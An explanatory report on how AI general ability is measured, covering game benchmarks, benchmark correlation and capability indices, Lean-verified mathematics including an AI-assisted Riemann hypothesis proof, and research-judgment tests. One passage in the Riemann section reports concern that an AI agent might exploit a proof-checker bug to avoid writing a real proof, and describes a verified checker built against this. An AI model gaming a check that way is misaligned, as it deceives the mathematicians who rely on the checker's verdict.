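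A harness can also give a model help that it would not have elsewhere. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few of the public games. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one game with this harness and 0 without it, but on another game it scored 0 either way. The adapter differs because it contains no strategy for these games, and developers can use the same memory features for other work.

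The Duke result also means the scores from March understate what models could do at the time with the right support. If ARC Prize ran one of those models with an adapter, we would know by how much. But a change of harness can't explain the whole rise, because the best score under the standard harness went from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in about six months. Developers may have trained their models on similar games they made themselves, which keeping the test games private doesn't prevent.

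Astra used actions efficiently, but it was expensive to run. Its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted. Where experiments are slow or dangerous and computing is cheap by comparison, the number of actions matters more than the money spent on computing.

### Getting better with practice

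Most people spend a few minutes on an ARC-AGI-3 game. Epoch AI tests learning over a much longer period with Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game in which the player explores a wilderness using a deck of cards. The part used in the test takes an experienced person two to four hours. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model normally plays it ten times, taking notes, and its score is the better of the last two attempts. The model has the rulebook but must find out for itself which 21 objectives earn points.

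In the first results, published on July 1 in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), three leading models played up to 30 times without improving. All stayed far below an expert who had reached 20 objectives. Much of their trouble came from "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, and a player making random moves lost 3.5.

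The models also kept building similar decks, even though the choice of deck could double the best possible score and they could experiment without penalty in most of their attempts. SpireZero had also stuck to familiar cards, but it learned only from rewards, while these models could read in their instructions that the early games were for exploring. Epoch concluded that AI systems were still fairly limited by what they had trained on.

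Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did better on average than the median person in Epoch's human study. According to Epoch AI's profile of its researcher *Benjamin Ou*, the model got a perfect score on more than half its attempts in its first tests by exploiting one powerful card that let it avoid most of the game's difficulties. This was not cheating, since the best human player had used the same card, but Epoch banned the card because it wanted to measure all-round play rather than the discovery of one trick.

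A high score can also come from playing well at the start, so Epoch calculates a separate learning score:

learning score = score after eight practice games − score with no practice games

If a model reaches 14 objectives with practice and 11 without, for example, its learning score is 3. When an outside firm audited the test in July, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports substantial improvement over ten games for Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

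The human figure comes from the thirteen people who completed the study, and it may be too high. Epoch could not make people learn the game twice, so it compared each person's last two games with their first two. The first two did not count, and if people took them less seriously, the method overstates how much they learned and makes the models look worse by comparison.

The auditors thought the test might still underestimate the models, because some models had filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions uncorrected. They suggested making the models reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. As with ARC-AGI-3, the result depends on how much of its memory the model has to manage itself.

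Epoch's other game test, SpireClimb, has models play Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. The models do much worse at the hardest difficulty.

| Player | Slay the Spire, hardest setting | Slay the Spire 2, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
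| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | 85% | About 95% |

The first game is nearly ten years old, and models' training data includes a lot about it. The sequel came out in 2026, so the training data includes less about it, and Astra's wins there suggest that it isn't just repeating published advice. The higher percentage for the sequel doesn't mean that Astra plays it better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Specialized programs such as SpireZero still win far more often at the hardest settings of both games, though each program can play only one of them.

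AI agents have also finished long games. Google's Gemini 4 Argon took 27 hours to complete Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools in a large computer-generated landscape. Fans have described the recipes and the route to the ending in detail online, so the run is better evidence of AI's ability to carry out a long plan than of its ability to work out unfamiliar rules.

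### How large are these worlds?

An ARC-AGI-3 game is a small world for its developers but not for a new player. The developers have a complete list of the game's states, at least in principle. Their software maps the positions a player can reach, and they replay recorded solutions to make sure the same moves always have the same results. The player starts without a list. She has to guess what the objects are, what her actions do and what would count as winning, and revise her guesses when they fail.

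AlphaZero never had to do any of this, but Binmore's large worlds require it, so ARC-AGI-3 tests part of open-ended competence. Astra's score is much better evidence of open-ended competence than any number of wins at chess.

The games still give the player large advantages that people lack in an ill-defined situation, such as Knight's manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The player can be sure that there is a goal, that other people have reached it, and that a handful of actions is enough. Nothing changes while she thinks, and she knows she has succeeded when the game moves on to the next level.

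ARC Prize itself describes the games' mechanics and goals as "deterministic" and "closed-ended", and it said from the beginning that a perfect score would not prove that a system has general intelligence. It regards Astra's result as real progress toward generalization, but not as a sign that Astra can handle the complexity of the real world.

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski proposed a harder kind of test in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI Testbeds* (2024). In a game of Knightian uncertainty, the rules, rewards and available actions can change abruptly. The agent has to adapt during play, with no warning, no data from the new version and no model of how it works. A player who can't list the changes in advance faces the stronger of Knight's two kinds of uncertainty.

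ARC-AGI-3 does not meet this definition. Later levels add new mechanics, but the player can see when a new level begins, and the mechanics build on what she has already learned. She never has to discover that a correct belief has become false. The updates to Slay the Spire 2 did change the rules SpireZero played by, but the agent then had hundreds of millions of decisions in which to adjust.

Epoch could make Earthborne Rangers more like such a game. It currently removes the banned card from the rulebook and the card list before the first attempt. If it removed the card after the sixth attempt without telling the model, the model would have to notice that its best strategy no longer worked, throw out part of its notes and find another strategy in the few remaining attempts. A high score after that would be evidence of an ability that neither test currently measures.

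Even this would be a small world from the designer's point of view, because somebody has to think of each change and program it. As in Leung's model, what matters is the world's size relative to the player. A test can come closer to real uncertainty by giving the player less to rely on, but apart from bugs, the player will never meet a surprise that nobody intended.

A test can get around the limits of a single designer's imagination by using games from many designers. Togelius's proposal to sample from a wide range of games does this only in part, because all the games have to fit one formal language. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose drawing on every game that people have made, or could make, for other people to enjoy, and comparing AI with human players who have had the same amount of experience. As a first step, they used language models and human helpers to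 produce 100 games based on popular app-store titles. The best of the seven models they tested scored less than a tenth of the human average on most of the games. Those models predate GPT-6 Astra, and similarly low scores were normal on ARC-AGI-3 until the summer.

Success across such a collection would be much harder to explain by practice on one type of game. It would also require skills that ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out, such as quick reactions and knowledge of human culture. But people only enjoy games they can learn, so designers give clear feedback, make progress possible and remove whatever leaves players hopelessly stuck. Even a very broad sample of games would therefore contain few situations like the manufacturer's.

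## Correlations between tasks, in people and in AI models

People often judge general ability from one visible skill. Good chess players get a reputation for being clever, and several countries have put chess in the school curriculum partly in the hope that it will help children with other subjects. Psychologists have tested whether better chess players are more intelligent and whether learning chess helps children in other subjects. Their statistical methods also apply to AI models, whose scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together.

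### Chess skill and intelligence

*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with a total of 1,779 participants. It reported correlation coefficients (*r*), which are 0 for two unrelated measures and 1 for two that rise together exactly along a straight line. Chess skill had an average correlation of 0.24 with four broad abilities: solving new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. Squaring 0.24 shows that about 6 percent of the variation in chess skill is associated with variation in ability. The correlation was highest for numerical ability (0.35) and lowest for visual and spatial ability (0.13).

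By these figures, chess skill is a real but weak sign of intelligence. If someone is two standard deviations better at chess than the average player, the best guess is that their general ability is 2 × 0.24 = 0.48 standard deviations above the average player's, or about 7 IQ points. Learning that someone plays chess at all is almost as informative. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players outscore non-players by about half a standard deviation on tests of mental ability.

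The relationship was weaker among stronger players. The correlation with the ability to solve new problems was 0.32 in samples of players without official ratings and 0.14 in samples of rated players. Perhaps experienced players rely more on what they know about chess and less on general reasoning. But the rated players in these samples were also unusually similar in strength, which lowers any correlation, just as height predicts little among professional basketball players. The standard deviation of their ratings averaged 148 points, compared with 200 for the rating system as a whole. That narrower spread would reduce a correlation of 0.32 to about 0.24, so it could explain only part of the difference. Age may also matter, since all the adults had ratings and most of the children did not.

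### Does learning chess improve other skills?

Chess might develop the mind, or more able people might be more likely to take it up and do well at it. Experiments can separate these explanations. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, combined 24 studies of chess lessons in schools. On average, children who had lessons finished 0.34 standard deviations ahead of those who did not, and the gain was somewhat larger in math than in reading.

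Most of these studies compared chess lessons with ordinary school activities. Any exciting new activity with a keen instructor might raise scores for a while, so a better experiment includes an active control group, which spends the same time on another new activity. The gains from other kinds of training nearly vanished when compared with active control groups. The table gives the gains, in standard deviations, that Sala and Gobet report for training in chess, music and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it).

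| Training and outcome | No substitute activity | Active control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: mental and school skills | 0.34 (all studies) | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music: mental and school skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory: other skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory: other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The last row is near transfer, and it survives the stricter comparison. The other rows are far transfer.

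One study with an active control group cannot settle the matter for chess, so Sala and Gobet ran two experiments of their own. In the larger one, described in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017), 233 Italian schoolchildren had 25 hours of lessons in either chess or checkers, or no lessons in either. The groups did not differ significantly on a math test afterward. In a separate trial in England, 1,965 pupils learned chess for a year. A year after the lessons ended, they did no better on public examinations in math, science or reading than 1,900 pupils who had not had them.

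*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues) pooled earlier meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music, chess and exercise games. The average far transfer was zero after correcting for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results. A later review, *Cognitive training* (Gobet and Sala), still describes chess as the exception because it has too few good experiments, though the few available also suggest no far transfer.

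These courses lasted only about 25 to 30 hours, so they don't show what ten years of serious play would do. Research on expertise gives a reason to doubt that it would do much more. Chess masters recognize tens of thousands of configurations of pieces, but that knowledge is useless away from the board. Even within chess, players do somewhat worse in openings they don't specialize in.

### How a game can indicate ability without producing it

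Skill at chess can be a sign of general ability even if playing chess doesn't increase that ability, because people's scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain it. Others explain it without a general ability, suggesting that tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities or that abilities help one another develop. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary of these correlations, which hardly anyone disputes, from *g* as their cause. The summary is enough to justify guessing at a person's other skills from how well she plays chess.

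That guess relies on a correlation among people, so it doesn't extend to a chess engine. Engines that differ greatly in chess strength all fail completely at everything else, which leaves no correlation to measure. Researchers test language models on many different tasks, so they can check whether the scores are correlated.

### What a principal component is

Principal component analysis can be applied to a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, this component will be close to a plain average and will capture most of the differences in the table. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Factor analysis is similar, but it assumes that each score has a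 part shared with other tests and a part of its own, and its factors are meant to explain only the shared part.

If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for a share of the variation equal to

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With five tests, the share is 20 percent when *r* is 0, 60 percent when *r* is 0.5 and 92 percent when *r* is 0.9. It also depends on the number of tests, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

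Several groups have run such analyses on AI models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covers the most models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a leaderboard from July 2026 and counts the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. The others are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Krakauer, 2026) and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI).

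| Analysis | Test-takers | Tests | Share of variation on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human studies | People | Varies | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | About 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About half |

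A single dimension therefore accounts for at least as much of the variation among models as among people, and usually more. One reason is that the models span several years of rapid progress. The oldest do badly at everything and the newest do well, which raises all the correlations. The narrow range of strength among rated chess players had the opposite effect on their correlations.

To remove this effect, Krakauer measured how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so models that do unusually well on one benchmark for their age still tend to do well on the others. In Zhu's factor analysis, a similar adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. That drop is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

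### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this regularity to put models on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. No model has been tested on all of them, and old benchmarks can't distinguish between new models once they all get nearly full marks. The index handles this the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. If models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, A and C can be compared through B's two results.

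Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. A model with capability *C* should have an average score on a benchmark of

1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α, its slope, determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

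ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. Because of this difference, a model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

Epoch AI reported in its November 11, 2026 newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later. By the formula, a model at 174 should score about 91 percent on WeirdML and over 99 percent on ARC-AGI, so comparisons among the leading models depend on harder benchmarks.

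The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, but equal gains on the index are not necessarily equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point also depends on the assumptions behind the scale. An increase from 150 to 170 might matter much more or much less in practice than an increase from 130 to 150.

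### What is left over

In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component had borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced math. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and suggested that it reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on agents and coding.

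Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between the leftovers were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer sees this as evidence of specialization beneath the general factor, but the subtraction alone would produce most of the negative correlation. When the first component is close to a plain average, each model's five leftovers must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. If the leftovers add up to exactly zero and have equal spread, their average correlation is −0.25.

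The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition math correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with short programming exercises (0.53). These may be two real groups of skills, but 19 models are too few to be confident.

Other studies have found more dimensions. Zhu cites one that found three among 29 models and another that found eight among 60, though the second used a looser rule for what counts as a dimension. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such results conflict because the count depends on which tests and models the researchers include.

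### From a common factor to open-ended competence

A high score on the common factor may not mean that a model has general intelligence or can cope with ill-defined situations, partly because nearly all the benchmarks are small worlds. Factor analysis can only detect what differs between the tests, so if models relied heavily on having a clear task and a known standard of success, the analysis would not detect it.

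The models also learn from overlapping internet text, and most use a similar design. Developers know the popular benchmarks and work to improve their models' scores on them, which has no close parallel among participants in psychological studies. Ilić and Gignac suggest that their factor may represent achievement, meaning knowledge and skills a model has already acquired, rather than the ability to deal with something new.

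Even a factor that explains most of the differences between models may not correspond to anything inside a single model. Suppose three developers have small, medium and large budgets, and each spends half on coding data and half on legal data. Their models score 30, 50 and 70 percent on both a coding test and a law test. The two scores correlate perfectly, but if one developer then spent more on coding data alone, its model might not improve at law. Similarly, better chess players tend to be better at math, but chess lessons don't seem to improve children's math.

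Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Early language models fit the deep world, because training on general text was enough to beat specialized programs at many language tasks. Claudiness and the amount developers spend on training material for particular industries are each a little evidence for the contingent world.

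This difference matters a great deal for forecasting open-ended competence. In the deep world, a model that keeps improving at benchmarks should also improve at tasks nobody has thought of testing. In the contingent world, it improves at tasks that a developer has identified and found data for, which nobody can do for a situation nobody has foreseen. Developers could still cover very many tasks this way, and Epoch doubts that there is any limit in principle.

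### Does the factor predict unlike tests?

IQ tests are small worlds too, made up of short puzzles and questions with fixed answers. Most jobs are far less well defined, but the tests still predict how well people do them. Burgoyne and colleagues describe mental ability as the single best predictor of performance at work and in education. This predictive power is the best reason to take a common factor seriously.

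IQ scores would predict less well if people trained for the tests. After working-memory training, for example, a memory test would overstate a child's general ability. A benchmark may likewise overstate a model's general ability if developers train the model on similar tasks. The human evidence shows that closed tests can predict open-ended performance, but finding out whether they do so for AI requires comparing models' test scores with their performance in paid work and other uses outside tests.

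Scores on existing benchmarks can be predicted fairly accurately from one another. Zhu took four benchmarks that imitate paid work or customer service and predicted the scores on each from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77 percent of the variation. Release dates and model size alone accounted for 46 percent, so the average contains a good deal of information beyond the fact that newer models are better. Using three factors instead of an average raised the figure to 81 percent, but the average did better with a different family of prediction methods. The test was not very demanding, because the eleven always included the other three work-like benchmarks.

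Epoch AI found that models' scores had a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields, such as math and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same field. This gap is smaller than one would expect if each field required a separate skill. Wide differences in the models' ages inflate both figures.

A measure from outside the set would be a better test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the index, compared its capability scores with "time horizons" from the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Single benchmarks usually predicted time horizons less well than the combined score did, and the typical benchmark accounted for 62 percent of the variation. A few predicted them better, but each of those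 had at most 13 models in common with METR's data. These results support the combined scale, but they don't test it on ill-defined work, because METR's tasks also have defined goals and scores.

Epoch AI has proposed testing whether the common factor predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on. People outside a company don't know what its model was trained on, so they can't easily tell what is unusual for it. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to such a benchmark because its games are unfamiliar and private. GPT-6 Astra, the first model to complete nearly all of it, also held the record on the index until November 2026. This is one success for the factor, but it concerns only which model did best, not how well models in general would do.

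The second prediction is harder because the formula for the index requires the benchmark's difficulty, which Epoch can estimate only after several models have tried the benchmark. In the spring of 2026, leading models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which nobody could have calculated from their scores on other benchmarks. For a task as unusual as running a company through a new kind of crisis, there may never be enough results to estimate the difficulty. The index gives some reason to expect a model that scores 174 to handle the crisis better than one that scores 150, but no way to calculate whether either would handle it well.

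## Research with and without an automatic check

In research, unlike in most benchmark tasks, nobody can list in advance the ideas that might solve a problem. But in some fields, anyone can easily check whether a proposed solution works. Comparing AI's record in those fields with its record where only experts can judge the work helps separate a small world's closed list of options from its fixed standard of success.

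Mathematics has the firmest standard of correctness. Once a theorem is written in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can accept or reject any formal proof of it. The checker permits only steps that follow certain rules of logic, so the search for a proof below a given length is, strictly speaking, an intractable small world, like chess. But knowing the permitted steps gives a mathematician very little guidance, since the hard part is usually inventing the right concepts and intermediate results.

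An automatic check lets a system succeed even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 produces a valid proof, each attempt costs $3, and a computer can check each one for 10 cents. A valid proof then costs $3,100 on average. If an expert had to spend $10,000 worth of time checking each attempt instead, a valid proof would cost about $10 million. Developers can also use the check in training, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof.

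### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking, because there are too many steps to do by hand. In Lean, a small component called the kernel checks every step.

The kernel checks only that a proof fits the formal statement, so people have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the blog Xena, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone could write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. This mistake would do little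 harm, because no proof of a false claim should pass, but a mistake that made a theorem too easy to prove would be more dangerous.

A formal statement can be hard to check. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

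Sometimes the code proves less than a reader might assume. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with such code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a related problem with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. Three researchers found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not correspond to its written proof, so showing that one is correct doesn't show that the other is.

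### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how many primes there are up to a given size. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library. People had therefore defined what would count as success before any AI system achieved it.

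On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he found with the company's model Claude. It also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read. Torres notes that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

People supplied the question, the formal statement, the checking software and the published mathematics that the proof builds on. Alpöge also supplied much of the direction. He had seen how to combine two ideas in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude toward a similar combination for the primes. Claude contributed many of the decisive steps, including some in areas Alpöge did not know well, and together they turned the argument into Lean code. Alpöge released it before he had mastered all the mathematics in it.

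Expert guidance may have made the proof possible. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis, although it found a new result on a related question while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago." The proof came three months later, after long collaboration with a specialist. By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarizes. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a model can do with an expert, but weaker evidence of what it can do alone.

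The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The communities had worked through four questions that Buzzard recommends asking about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI.

| Question | How people checked |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the usual one? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement |
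| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

The last question had become more pressing during the year. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner writes that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He still built a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

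Checking the proof was far easier than searching for it. The exported proof is a file of about 62 gigabytes, and the number of possible files of that size is roughly a 1 followed by 148 billion zeros. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche checked the file in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

Checking a proof is much slower without a formal version, as a rival proof shows. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026). The number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying it for months and thought it looked good so far. Torres reports that the draft is 940 pages long and that, about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. AI is therefore making ordinary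 proofs easier to check too, but someone still has to decide whether each reported problem is real and whether the author can repair it.

AI also helped to shorten Alpöge's proof, and Lean can confirm that a shorter version is valid. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it passed all his checks the next day. He has also been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page second draft still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. No program can confirm that such a guide gives a mathematician the right idea of why the theorem is true.

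The proof came earlier than well-informed people expected. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Their surprise is a reason to expect faster progress in mathematics and in fields with similar checks. It's a weaker reason to expect the same elsewhere, because the forecasters may have erred partly by underestimating how much an automatic check helps.

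### Answer keys and original programs

In physics, the check may be an answer that a person has already worked out. This is a weaker check than Lean because the person may have made a mistake. An answer key works well while its writers are more reliable than the system being tested, but once they aren't, someone has to investigate every disagreement. A test with an answer key also has to consist of well-defined calculations, so it leaves out much of what physicists do before they calculate, such as deciding which simplification of nature is worth studying.

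Programmers who rebuild old video games have a better answer key, the game itself. The original developers wrote source code, which a compiler translated into the machine code that players bought. To recover the source code, hobbyists write a candidate, compile it and compare the result with the original. If the two match exactly, the candidate is correct for that part of the game, no matter how it was written. This automatic comparison makes the work well suited to AI agents, but the task is much narrower than designing the original game. The designers had to decide what would be fun, with no finished product to compare their work against.

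### Two tests of research judgment

Researchers also have to decide which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure parts of this judgment, and AI models did very well on one and badly on the other.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design and interpret experiments on a problem someone else has chosen. It has eight tasks in AI development, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test describes an experiment in general terms, and a second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports the results. The first model then proposes another experiment. The model under test can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and its final score comes from test data it never sees.

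For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best human attempt at each. They measured how much computing the best expert and the model each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The 95 percent interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be fairly small.

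The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models are therefore improving faster at saving computing time than at finding solutions the experts could not.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. At first the researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals to which a researcher confidently gave clearly different scores. Other researchers' scores supported that researcher's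 preference an estimated 77 percent of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of pairs, and Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any other model from guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so Fable 5's result is only about two standard errors above chance.

| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
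| Task | Plan and interpret experiments on a given problem | Choose the better of two research proposals |
| Standard of success | A score on hidden test data | An experienced researcher's preference |
| Feedback during the task | After every experiment | None |
| Best model's result | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts | 60% |
| Human result | The standard of comparison | 77% (estimated) |

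The most obvious explanation for the difference is feedback. In TasteVal, a model gets results within hours and can replace a bad idea, so it can do well without much foresight. In TASTE, the model has to judge a project before anyone has carried it out. Jaffe and Sherburn could measure how much of Opus 5.5's advantage depends on feedback by letting models propose only one experiment, without revising it.

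The standards of success also differ. No one has carried out the TASTE proposals to see which were better, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could be right. But the mistakes that Baig and colleagues describe make it unlikely that this explains all of the disagreement. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's estimated probability that one was better by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, models did 17 percentage points better when they could not see the question.

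A third possibility is that developers have trained models on work like TasteVal's, where they can score the results automatically, and have little comparable material for judging proposals. One of the benchmark's creators wrote in a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* that if training toward one hard-to-check benchmark carried over well to other work, models would probably already be much stronger in general.

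### Small worlds or cheap checks?

One interpretation of these results is that AI is still stronger inside small worlds than outside them. In mathematics and TasteVal, people had fixed part of the problem before the system began, by writing the theorem or building the scoring program. In TASTE, where nobody had defined what makes a research project good, the models did little better than guessing.

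More money for checking would not entirely solve this problem. Baig and colleagues modeled their proposals on human-written ones meant for one or two researchers working for four months, with up to $15,000 of computing a month. Carrying out all 50 proposals in the benchmark on that scale would cost up to $3 million in computing, plus salaries. The results would settle some disagreements, such as whether a technique works. But about a fifth of the disagreements arose because researchers weighed a project's importance, novelty and chance of success differently, and they could still disagree about that after seeing every result.

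Alternatively, the difficulty of checking an answer may matter more than whether the world is closed. KataGo's losses to a weak player showed that a small world is not enough for reliable performance. A closed list of options doesn't seem necessary either, since AI did well both in TasteVal, where nobody listed the experiments a model could propose, and in a forecasting tournament, where nobody listed the facts that might decide a question. In each case, there was eventually a real result that people could score. Proof search has a closed list of legal steps, but the list was of little practical help with the Riemann hypothesis. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao had said that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

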